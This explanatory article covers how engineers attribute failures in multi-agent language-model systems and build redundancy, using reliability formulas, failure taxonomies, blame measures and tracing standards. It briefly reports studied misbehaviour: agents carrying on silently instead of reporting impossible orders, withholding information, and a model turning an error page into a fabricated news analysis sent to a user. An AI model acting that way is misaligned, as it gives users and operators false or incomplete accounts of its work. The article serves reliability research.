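# Tracing failures to components and building redundancy into multi-agent AI systems

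## How a system of several AI agents fails

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several agents share one task. An agent is a language model with a role, a set of instructions and usually some tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. Companies and researchers use these systems to write software, look things up and run computer infrastructure. When a run fails, the people operating the system want to know what to fix. Failure attribution means identifying the component, and usually the step, responsible for the failure. Operators also want to keep one faulty component from ruining the whole run, so they borrow two methods from reliability engineering, redundancy (assigning several agents to one job) and fault isolation (designing the system to keep a fault from spreading beyond where it arose).

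In a simple example, four agents work together to write business briefs, and a user asks how much a company's sales grew in 2025. A planner, or orchestrator, splits the request into tasks and assigns them to the other agents. A searcher finds the sales figures on the web, an analyst computes the growth rate, and a writer turns the result into a paragraph. Information travels between them through channels, such as messages, tool results, summaries and shared memory. A component is anything that can be at fault, including agents, channels and tools. Each model call or tool call is a step, and a trace records the steps of one run in order, along with what each agent received and produced.

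Reliability here means the probability that an agent does its part correctly when its input is correct. As an invented example, suppose the planner has a reliability of 0.99, the searcher 0.90, the analyst 0.98 and the writer 0.95.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, so that the user gets a wrong result. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. The definition of a fault leaves room for judgement because somebody has to decide which of several contributing defects to call the cause.

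The company sold goods worth $80 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2025, so the right answer is growth of 25%. The fault is that the searcher's instructions do not mention reporting periods. It can cause no errors for months, since most pages the searcher opens give full-year figures. One day the search tool returns a page that leads with the half-year figure, $48 million, and the searcher takes it for the whole of 2025. The system now contains an error, though no user could notice it yet.

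The searcher then sends the figure to the analyst. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, the searcher has now failed as a component, and its failure is an external fault for the analyst. The analyst correctly compares 48 with 80 and reports a fall of 40%. The writer then produces a paragraph about collapsing sales. The system fails only when the user receives that paragraph.

The error appears in the writer's output, even though the writer did its job correctly. In longer runs, more steps separate the original error from its visible effects. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes how a hallucinated fact or a misrouted message spreads through successive rounds until the original cause is hard to see. The goal of attribution is therefore to find the decisive error, the mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.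 In this example, that is the searcher's misreading of the page.

Many errors never become failures at all. Had the user asked only about 2024, the wrong figure for 2025 would have done no harm.

### The series formula

Parts are in series, by the definition in the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*, when the failure of any one of them before the mission ends makes the whole system fail. The arrangement in space or time does not matter. The reliability of a series system is the product of the reliabilities of its parts:

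R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

According to a US military handbook on the website of the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), the formula comes from the German V-1 missile programme of the Second World War and is also called Lusser's law. For the pipeline, it gives 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83, so about one brief in six is wrong, although even the worst agent is right nine times in ten.

The product also shows where improvement would help most. A perfect planner would raise the system's success rate only to 0.84, while a searcher at 0.99 would raise it to 0.91. Handoffs between the agents can also fail. If each of the three works 99 times in 100, the system's success rate drops from 0.83 to about 0.80.

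Chain length reduces reliability the most. A chain of 100 steps, each with a reliability of 0.99, has an overall reliability of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Raising that to 0.90 would require a reliability of about 0.999 per step. Long chains are common. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that agents resolving issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps. At 0.99 per step, 40 steps would have an overall reliability of 0.67.

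The formula rests on two assumptions, and language-model agents strain both.

It requires that faults strike independently. In practice a hard task is hard for everyone, and agents built on one model tend to stumble together. For the four-agent pipeline this hardly matters. If the agents' failures never coincided, the system would succeed 82% of the time; if they coincided as much as possible, 90%. For the 100-step chain it matters enormously. Should all 100 steps fail on the same one task in a hundred, the chain's reliability would be 0.99 instead of 0.37. So the famous decay of long chains is partly a product of the independence assumption, and a measured per-step rate does not settle how a long run will do. (In a series system shared faults help. Among redundant agents the same overlap is a danger, known as common-cause failure.)

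The formula also holds only if no later agent corrects an earlier agent's mistakes. If later agents correct a fraction c of an agent's mistakes, that agent's effective reliability rises from r to r + (1 − r)c. An analyst that corrected half of the searcher's mistakes would raise the searcher's effective reliability from 0.90 to 0.95 and the pipeline's reliability from 0.83 to 0.88.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how large c is in practice. It studies debates, in which several agents answer the same question and revise their answers after reading one another's. Of 500 debates that ended correctly, 91.2% contained at least one error, as labelled by a procedure that had no access to the outcomes. This figure overstates the amount of repair, because not all of these errors would have made the final answer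 wrong. Successful and failed debates differed mostly in whether the agents corrected their mistakes. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups, but failures to recover from a mistake appeared in 94% of failed debates and only 37% of successful ones.

Errors are easier to repair in a debate, though, because every agent can work on the whole question, whereas the analyst in the pipeline sees only a number. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs of 2026 models, including Opus-5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, in which each agent held documents the others could not see. No agent in any run went back to a source to test a factual claim that another agent had made. Agents sometimes redid a calculation, but that would not catch a half-year figure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)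 describes a similar case, in which the later stages of a sequential pipeline committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. A c near zero therefore looks like the sensible starting assumption for a pipeline with no built-in checks, at least for facts that only one agent has looked up.

### The MAST taxonomy

The product formula uses only how often each part fails. The usual reference for how agents fail is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts first read 150 traces from five frameworks (software packages for building agent teams) and noted what went wrong, without a prior list of failures. Three annotators then labelled traces in rounds of five, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. This produced 14 failure modes in three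 groups, which the team applied to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

| Group | Failure modes, with share of all recorded failures | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps 15.7%; not recognising that the task is complete 12.4%; disobeying the task specification 11.8%; losing conversation history 2.8%; disobeying the role 1.5% | 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | Action not matching reasoning 13.2%; drifting off the task 7.4%; guessing instead of asking 6.8%; resetting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% | 32% |
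| Verification | Incorrect verification 9.1%; missing or incomplete verification 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% | 23.5% |

ChatDev, a team of agents that act as a software company, was asked to program a word game without a fixed word list, but the game it produced used one. In another case, logins kept failing because a phone agent did not tell its supervisor what format the username needed, and the supervisor did not ask. A chess program passed review because it compiled, though no agent had tested whether it followed the rules of chess.

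The annotators' agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is high, but it comes from 15 traces and from people who had just negotiated the definitions. A language model, OpenAI's o1, labelled the full collection. It found 77% of the failures that the human experts had marked, and 83% of its labels matched theirs. The percentages in the table are good enough to rank common failure modes above rare ones, but not for much finer comparisons.

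The results from Cemri and colleagues also come from older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others of that generation or earlier. The seven frameworks they tested failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The team conjectured that better models alone would not fix the problem, and pointed to ChatDev, where adding a check against the task's overall objective raised success by 15.6% with the same model. This shows that design matters, but not how the mix of failures shifts as models improve.

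Newer counts exist, but none is a direct update of the table. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent that diagnoses outages in computer systems. Failed runs showed an average of 2.6 distinct failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash (the strongest of the three models), 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. Repeating steps, MAST's most common mode, was largely harmless here; over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs did it, since an agent queries the same metric again to learn whether a repair has worked. A mismatch between reasoning and action, the largest entry under "misalignment between agents", appeared in 92% of Kimi-K2's failures. Only one agent was involved, working with tools, which suggests that this mismatch is often not a problem between agents. Without it, that group's share falls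 from 32% to 19%.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, ran three frameworks on 200 web tasks with the model deepseek-v4-flash. They had people annotate 536 failed runs out of 600 and sorted the failures into four categories derived from MAST. The main failure was an unresolved problem in the running environment in 203 runs, a mismatch between plan, action and outcome in 139, a violated constraint in 125, and repetition without progress in 69. Agreement on the main category was only 0.62 (on Fleiss' kappa, a related scale for more than two annotators), which is probably closer to what to expect when people label long, messy traces.

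Shekkizhar and colleagues drew up their own list of 20 failure modes for agents that serve different owners, and they state that it covers which failures occur, not how often. There may be no universal list. The Berkeley group behind MAST has since built a tool that derives a separate taxonomy from each system's own traces. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool's lists for six domains had an average overlap of 0.14, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means no shared entries.

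### How agents differ from ordinary software parts

An agent's behaviour is partly random, whereas reliability engineering was developed for parts that behave the same way under the same conditions, or at least wear out in regular patterns. In the formal model of Qi and colleagues, the agent's action and the tool's response are each drawn from a probability distribution at every step. The agent then writes the outcome into its memory, so an unlucky draw becomes part of the input to every later step.

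Agent systems can behave differently from run to run even when the model's temperature, the parameter that controls random variation, is set to zero. Luan and colleagues reran each failed task from the start at that setting, and the same failure came back only 68% of the time. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. The searcher's 0.90 therefore has to be a frequency over many runs, and a single pass or fail is weak evidence of it. Avižienis and colleagues call faults that engineers cannot reliably trigger again "elusive." Most of the design faults left in large conventional programs are elusive, but agent systems have such faults from the first day.

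Agents also exchange natural language, whereas ordinary programs pass data in fixed formats that a machine can check. *MASLab* (2025) traced between 22% and 57% of the errors of one framework, AgentVerse, to wrongly formatted replies, depending on the test. The model was small and is now dated, but the problem persists. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a program in a personal-assistant system that read a model's answer by line position and went wrong whenever the model left out a line. A correctly formatted message can be just as damaging if its content has changed along the way. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw price ceilings and approval requirements drop out when one agent passed a task to another. In the example pipeline, a planner could specify full-year sales and the searcher could still receive a request for "2025 sales", and a format check would not catch the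 change.

Finally, agents often fail without any signal. A conventional program that meets an impossible value tends to stop with an error message, whereas an agent tends to carry on and write something. Such a silent failure is a run that misses its goal without a crash or an error message. (In the older vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues this is an "unsignaled" failure, and "silent" means that the system delivers nothing at all.)

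Wu documented 22 incidents of this kind over eight weeks in the assistant system, which had 4,286 automated tests. In one, a logging bug saved a web server's error page instead of the day's news items. The model turned the error page into an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". The incidents stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, and roughly 70% were discovered when a person read the output and found it odd. The incidents come from one system with one operator, and Wu selected them for being silent, so they can't be used to estimate how common silent failures are.

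## What counts as the cause of a failure

A failed run usually contains several mistakes, so naming one as the cause requires a rule for choosing. The choice was easy in the sales example because only the searcher misread anything. It is harder in longer runs. Researchers have proposed at least three rules for these, and the rules can point to three different agents in the same run.

### The earliest decisive error

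The standard definition comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The paper also introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which human experts marked the agent and the step at fault.

The definition assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The pair (i, t) stands for a mistake by agent i at step t. Replacing that mistake with a correct action produces a modified run, τ(i,t). The mistake is decisive if the replacement turns failure into success:

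Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest, meaning the pair with Δ(i,t) = 1 and the smallest t.

The definition is vague about what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues leave the earlier steps unchanged and adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would also remove every later mistake, so almost any early mistake would count as decisive, even a harmless one. On a narrower reading, the later agents respond to the corrected step as they normally would. An engineer can test that version, but a failure can also disappear by chance, as it often did in the reruns by Luan and colleagues. A careful definition would therefore compare success rates with and without the correction over many reruns.

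The human annotators used a slightly different rule. According to a summary of their guidelines in *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automated debugging, they first chose the agent with the most serious mistake and then marked that agent's first mistake. The formula instead picks the earliest decisive error by any agent. If a planner makes a small decisive error and a searcher later makes a glaring one, the formula identifies the planner as the cause, but the annotators would probably blame the searcher.

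### Rules based on recovery

The two main alternatives both depend on whether the team could still have saved the run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the TraceElephant benchmark, defines the cause as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. Formally, this is the smallest t such that every feasible continuation of the first t steps ends in failure.

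Read strictly, that condition would hardly ever hold before the last step, since a language model can always do something unexpected. The writer might look up the sales figure again for no particular reason. Chen and colleagues therefore count a mistake as recoverable if a later component has the explicit job of catching it, and if that component misses the mistake, they hold it responsible. In their example, an agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later lets it through, so the verifier is responsible. If the team had no verifier, the first agent would be responsible, so attribution under this rule depends on how the work is divided as well as on what the agents did.

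In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the first unrecoverable failure in a run. Their annotators mark every failure, then pick the earliest one from which the team of agents did not actually recover. Under this rule, the agent that made the mistake is still responsible even if a verifier should have caught it.

A hypothetical run shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose the team that writes business briefs now includes a checker, which is told to compare every figure with its source. The planner is told to try the company's annual report first.

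| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Overlooks the annual report and sends the searcher to a subscription database |
| 2 | Searcher | Cannot log in, and reports the problem |
| 3 | Planner | Tells the searcher to use the open web |
| 4 | Searcher | Takes the half-year figure of $48 million for the full year |
| 5 | Analyst | Correctly computes a fall of 40% from the figures it received |
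| 6 | Checker | Approves the figure without opening the source |
| 7 | Writer | Writes a paragraph about collapsing sales |

The planner made the earliest decisive error, at step 1, because the annual report would have given the right figure. But under Barke and colleagues' rule, the searcher is to blame, at step 4, because the team recovered from the login problem. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, it is the checker, at step 6, because the run could still have succeeded until then.

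Each answer suggests a different repair, and a sensible operator might make all three. Barke and colleagues' rule seems the most useful for finding where wrong information came in, and Chen and colleagues' rule for finding out whether the checks work. The earliest-error rule does worst here because it picks out an error the team had already dealt with.

Something similar happened in a real run of Microsoft's Magentic-One from Who&When. In this system, an Orchestrator directs specialists such as WebSurfer, which browses the web, and FileSurfer, which handles local files. Who&When lists the cause as WebSurfer's failure at step 3 to access the documents it needed. Barke and colleagues object that the Orchestrator recovered from this by switching to FileSurfer. They blame FileSurfer's attempt at step 33 to read a file at a path that did not exist.

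Ma and colleagues also reviewed what appears to be the same run, and their notes match neither label. They see no obvious error at step 3. They find responsibility ambiguous around steps 30 to 32, because the Orchestrator had asked FileSurfer to open a paper that no agent had downloaded. They also note that the agents made a new plan and continued until a content filter ended the run at step 66, which makes it debatable whether FileSurfer's mistake was unrecoverable.

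### When no single correction helps

Redundancy creates a harder problem because a run can fail without a decisive error. Suppose three analysts compute the growth rate independently, and a voter (the component that compares their answers) passes on the majority answer. If all three wrongly report a fall of 40%, correcting any one of them doesn't prevent the failure, because the other two still outvote it. Δ is therefore 0 for every analyst, even though the analysts plainly produced the failure.

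The recovery-based rules give a poor answer because it depends on the order in which the analysts appear in the trace. The run can still succeed after one wrong answer but not after two, so failure becomes inevitable with whichever analyst comes second. The first unrecovered failure is that of whichever analyst comes first. If the three worked in parallel, their order only reflects how the run happened to be logged.

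The standard definition still works if all three analysts received the half-year figure from one searcher, because correcting the searcher repairs the run. It fails when the analysts make the error separately, or when their errors share a cause outside the trace, such as a weakness in the model all three use.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by making responsibility a matter of degree. They start with an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote caused the result. So they count how many other votes would have to change before a given vote became critical. If the smallest such number is N, then

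degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6. At 6–5, no other vote has to change, so each winning vote has a responsibility of 1. A vote for the loser has a responsibility of 0.

If one of the three analysts, B, had been right, A and C would still have outvoted B, but correcting A would then have changed the result. One other change is enough to make A critical, so N = 1 and A's responsibility is 1/2. The same goes for B and C. If an odd number n of agents all give the same wrong answer, each has a responsibility of 2/(n + 1), which is 1/3 for a team of five.

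Each degree of responsibility measures how close an agent was to being decisive, which is why Chockler and Halpern also propose it as a measure of fault tolerance. The degrees are not shares of one total, so the three analysts' degrees can add up to 1.5. A component with a responsibility of 1 for success has no backup. If all three analysts are right, each has a responsibility of 1/2 for the correct answer, and the team can lose one of them without harm.

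The full definition also excludes events that would have caused the failure if something else hadn't caused it first. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, but only Suzy's throw is a cause, as long as the model includes which rock hit. The same thing happens in an agent team when two searchers race and the analyst uses whichever result arrives first. If both searchers return wrong figures, only the faster one caused the resulting failure.

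Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. An agent's degree of blame is its expected responsibility across the situations it considered possible before it acted. In a firing squad of ten with one live bullet, the marksman who had the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0. If each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. For AI agents, the distinction would separate a searcher that ignored the heading "first half" from one whose page had no such heading. Both made a decisive error, but only the first had reason to doubt the figure.

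Some evidence suggests that people judge groups in this graded way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game and participants rated each member's responsibility for the result. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted the ratings better than either a plain counterfactual test or a model that scored each member by how far off their count was. Annotators who have to choose a single culprit may therefore be unable to record their full judgement.

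### Dividing one failure into shares

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, does produce shares. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a failed run, the players are the mistakes. Let v(S) be 1 if correcting the set of mistakes S makes the run succeed, and 0 if it does not. Now correct the mistakes one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of mistake i is the average of

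v(S with i added) − v(S)

over all possible orders, where S is the set of mistakes corrected before i.

The three analysts can be corrected in six orders. In each order, only the second correction changes the outcome, from failure to success. Each analyst is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2/6, or 1/3.

The same answer follows from the axioms in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*. Efficiency requires the shares of the players who affect the outcome to add up to the whole. Symmetry requires that a player's share not depend on its label, so three interchangeable analysts must each get a third. Another axiom, linearity, requires that when two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

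The two measures differ in useful ways, as a few small cases show.

| Mistakes in the run | What repairs it | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three analysts out of three | Correcting any two | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| Two analysts out of three | Correcting either one | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| A searcher and an analyst | Correcting both | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| An analyst and two backup searchers | Correcting the analyst and at least one searcher | 1/2 each | Analyst 2/3, searchers 1/6 each |

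With two mistakes, each has a Shapley value of 1/2 whether correcting one is enough or both must be corrected. The degree of responsibility differs between those cases. In the last row, only the Shapley value singles out the analyst. Every possible repair includes the analyst, so an engineer should start there.

Both measures take a lot of computation, so they are practical for a short list of suspected causes but much less so for every step of a long trace. Ten mistakes can be combined in 1,024 ways, and because agents behave partly at random, each combination would need several reruns to estimate a success rate. Chockler and Halpern prove that computing the degree of responsibility is also computationally hard in general.

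### Unclear orders and careless execution

Blame is also hard to place when one agent gives a bad order and another carries it out badly. Ma and colleagues describe a Magentic-One run that had to find an entry from August 2015 in NASA's archive of astronomy pictures. The Orchestrator told WebSurfer to click on a year control that the calendar didn't have. WebSurfer clicked on something unrelated to 2015 instead of reporting that the control was missing.

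Whether this failure has one cause, two or none depends on what would have happened if the agents had acted differently. If a valid order would have made the run succeed, and an honest report from WebSurfer would have prompted one, then both mistakes are decisive. Under the earliest-error rule, the Orchestrator is at fault, as in every case of this kind, because an order always comes before its execution. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the answer depends on whether WebSurfer's role includes reporting impossible orders. If WebSurfer would have botched a valid order too, the run could succeed only if both mistakes were corrected, so neither is decisive. The trace alone is not enough to determine which of these is true.

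Ma and colleagues found this sort of ambiguity in five of the runs they examined. In three of them, the Orchestrator told FileSurfer to open a PDF that WebSurfer had not clearly downloaded, so each of the three agents is only partly at fault. In such cases it is probably more useful to treat the channel between the agents as the faulty component. If agents had to confirm that a file or control exists before acting on it, and to report back when it doesn't, the team would catch the problem no matter which agent started it.

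### How far experts agree

Experts often disagree about the cause of a failure, as expected when the definitions leave this much open. The three annotators of Who&When spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them, which they settled by discussion. Chen and colleagues measured agreement before any discussion, using Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same reference points as Cohen's kappa. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

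Barke and colleagues report a much higher figure, an average Cohen's kappa of 0.89 between pairs of annotators on 30 runs. This may be partly because the figure seems to reflect agreement on the type of failure at least as much as on the step. Many of their runs were also simple, which left little to disagree about. They counted 52 failures in 39 runs of a retail customer-service agent and 55 in 42 runs of a system that handles cloud outages, or about 1.3 per run. The 44 Magentic-One runs contained 295 failures, almost seven per run.

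The most direct study of disagreement is *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark MP-Bench. Three experts independently read 289 logs from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team of agents for each task. They marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. The researchers deliberately gave the experts no shared view of what a correct run looks like.

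Of the steps that at least one of the three experts flagged, all three flagged only 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and one flagged the remaining 56.1%. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas about strategy. For example, one expert might expect the team to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

These percentages make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is. Suppose all three experts flag the same step in a log, and each also flags a different step of their own. They agree on the most important mistake, yet only one of the four flagged steps is unanimous. The experts could also flag as many steps as they liked, so a strict expert and a lenient one will disagree even if they understand the run in the same way. The figures are good evidence that most failed runs contain several steps that could reasonably be blamed, but they don't show that experts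 who had to pick one would disagree 84% of the time.

The re-annotation by Ma and colleagues is more informative for that narrower question. They reviewed 29 Magentic-One runs from Who&When, all on questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. They judged the existing label uncertain in 14 of the runs. In seven of the 14 they found no clear error at the labelled step, and five had the coordination problem described above.

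The most common reason, in nine of the 14, was that the team had made several attempts within one run. In the run about the NASA archive, the team made four. It first scrolled through the archive, then tried the calendar, and later tried to guess the pattern of the web addresses. Each attempt failed differently, and success in any of them would have been enough. A run with retries can therefore contain one decisive error per attempt. The earliest-error rule always selects the error in the first attempt, even though the last may have come much closer to the answer.

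Ma and colleagues then ran two language models three times on each case and checked how often they picked the labelled step. GPT-4o matched the label 44% of the time on the 15 certain cases and 24% on the 14 uncertain ones. GPT-5 matched it 53% and 7% of the time, respectively.

Doubtful labels explain only part of that gap. The uncertain runs tended to include more attempts, which makes them harder to diagnose even with reliable labels. In five of the 15 certain cases, the labelled step is the point where a content filter caused an error, which is easy to spot. Ma and colleagues also began examining the labels because the models' answers didn't match them, so their judgement of which labels were doubtful may not be fully independent of those answers.

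### One label or several

Earlier work had found that language models do little better than chance at naming the faulty step. In and colleagues argue that this is because the benchmarks accept only one answer. To test this, they ran each model three times on every log, ranked the steps by how many runs had flagged them, and compared that ranking with the experts' ranking. They scored the match using nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top of the list. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One logs, where random guessing scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the shorter CaptainAgent logs, where guessing scored 0.31.

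That clearly beats chance, but it doesn't establish that single labels caused the earlier poor results. Some of the improvement may come from a more forgiving measure, because In and colleagues did not score the same answers against both one label and several. They also note that repeated runs of one model disagree with each other, much as the experts do. They take this as a sign that the models capture different perspectives, but models that were guessing would also disagree.

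The experiments in *DoVer* suggest that a good part of the near-chance performance had a more mundane cause, the prompt. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the logs and added a reminder of the annotators' guidelines to the prompt. Although the labels hadn't changed, GPT-4o's accuracy on the Magentic-One runs in Who&When rose from 6% to 24%, where random guessing gets 4%. With the original prompt, the model had named a step beyond the end of the log in about one case in seven.

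Keeping one label also has good reasons behind it. A developer has to start the repair somewhere, and a single answer makes attribution methods easy to compare. Annotators agree fairly well when they share a rule, as they did in the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Barke and colleagues. Even the ranking in MP-Bench has a top entry, and In and colleagues recommend first fixing the steps that annotators chose unanimously.

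It is probably best to give a failure one label when experts working separately under a stated rule choose the same step, and several labels, each with its reason, when they don't. Benchmarks could then report the two groups separately. Which cases are counted can change which model looks better. In the re-annotation, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 53% to 44% on the cases with certain labels, but was slightly behind over all 29 cases, at about 31% to 34%. With so few runs, neither gap means much by itself, but a benchmark in which half the labels are doubtful could easily hide a real improvement.

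## Recording a run so that faults can be traced to agents and channels

An engineer has to see the page to tell whether the searcher misread it or received it with the heading missing, but many traces leave the page out. Who&When keeps what each agent wrote but omits most of what each agent received. By Chen and colleagues' count, developers cannot reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone in at least 21% of its 184 cases. Chen and colleagues reran the original system for one such case to recover the missing inputs, which removed most of the ambiguity.

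### What to record at each step

TraceElephant, the benchmark from the same paper, keeps a much fuller record. Each trace starts with metadata about the whole run: the task, the agents with their prompts and tools, and the system's design and code. Each step has a number, the agent's name, the complete input, the output and a log of any tool use. The complete input is everything the model received on that call, including its role instructions and the earlier messages still in its context. Two agents in one run can receive quite different histories, and a chronological list of outputs doesn't show which messages each agent received.

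A useful trace also links each step to the earlier steps whose content it used. Public collections often lack these links. In *CatchBench*, a benchmark for methods that audit agents, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had to assume that every step in 126 Who&When runs depended on all the steps before it. In every run, ranking the steps by these assumed links gave the same result as ranking them by position, so the links added no information.

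For the analyst in the business-brief team, a good record might look like this:

| Field | Analyst's step |
|---|---|
| Settings | Model version, temperature, role instructions, available tools |
| Full input | The planner's task and the searcher's message, exactly as they arrived |
| Tool use | Calculator, called with 48 and 80, returned −40% |
| Output | "Sales fell by 40%" |
| Links | Both sales figures come from the searcher's message at step 2 |

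### Capturing the record

Chen and colleagues collected their traces without changing the agents' code. They routed the agents' requests to the model provider through middleware, a small program that sits between the two. It stores each request with its settings, forwards it to the model, stores the response and passes it back to the agent. The researchers then used simple text patterns to extract the agents' names and mark the steps that used a tool.

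This arrangement records both ends of most channels between agents, because a message leaves the sender as a model response and appears again in the receiver's next request. The middleware cannot record what the software in between does, such as a function shortening a long message, but it records the shortened result. It captures tool calls only where they appear in model requests or responses, so important tools are worth logging separately.

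Recording need not slow the agents down much. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that a compact set of measurements takes a median of 674 microseconds per step, which is tiny compared with a model call that takes seconds.

The agent software can also report its own steps in a standard format. The main candidate is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. Its traces consist of spans, each recording one operation's timing, status and parent operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool. A companion document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, covers model calls.

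These conventions are still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), recent versions added spans for retrieving documents and conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. In May 2026 the whole set still had "Development" status.

Recording the text of messages is optional, which is the most important detail for attribution. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI models, describes content capture as "opt-in and sensitive". With content capture off, a trace can show which agent called which model, how long the call took and how many tokens (word fragments) it used, but not what the messages said. A trace of the faulty sales brief would therefore show four successful steps.

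### What the missing text costs

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) measured how much a model can diagnose from such a bare trace. Zhu and Pu generated 312 artificial traces, 216 of which contained a fault. In each faulty trace, one component picks a valid reference to the wrong record, such as an alias for a different order. The fault stays hidden until a later component uses the reference to update the wrong record. The update succeeds, and a final check then detects the mismatch.

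Five frontier language models had to determine whether each run had failed and where the fault began. Given the full trace, they identified the right step between 34% and 97% of the time, depending on the model. When they had only the generic fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry, they still detected almost every failure but identified the right step at most 0.5% of the time.

Hiding only the content of the decisions (which reference each component had chosen) reduced all five models' accuracy at identifying the fault's origin to zero. The missing evidence doesn't fully explain a score this low. The faulty traces come in pairs that differ only in where the fault entered. With that content hidden, the two traces in a pair look identical, but always naming one of the two origins would still score 50%. The models apparently named other steps, perhaps the later ones where the damage shows.

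The results apply to a minimal installation, because these faults are designed to leave no sign in the status fields and the OpenTelemetry trace tested here holds less than one with content capture switched on. When a thin trace fitted two origins equally well, two of the five models still named only one every time, even after instructions to check the evidence first.

TraceElephant shows a smaller but still large effect on real runs. It contains 220 failed runs: 91 from Magentic-One, 85 from CaptainAgent and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, and its planning and tool modules count as components. In the main test, the judge was GPT-4o, which could open any step and had the correct answer to the task.

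| What the judge could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Most of the drop in step accuracy comes from losing the inputs. Losing the metadata as well makes little further difference, probably because the prompts and the task appear in both. Chen and colleagues report a 76% gain from full traces, which is relative to an accuracy of 0.17 and equals 13 percentage points. A second method, which puts the whole trace into one prompt, showed a similar drop, from 0.28 to 0.16.

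Even with the full trace, the judge picked the right step in only 30% of cases, or 33% when it could rerun suspected steps. Without the correct answer to the task, its accuracy was 26%, or 28% with reruns. Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, the judge found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. The judge was GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so newer judges should do better overall, but they still can't read inputs that nobody recorded.

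### Sender, channel or receiver

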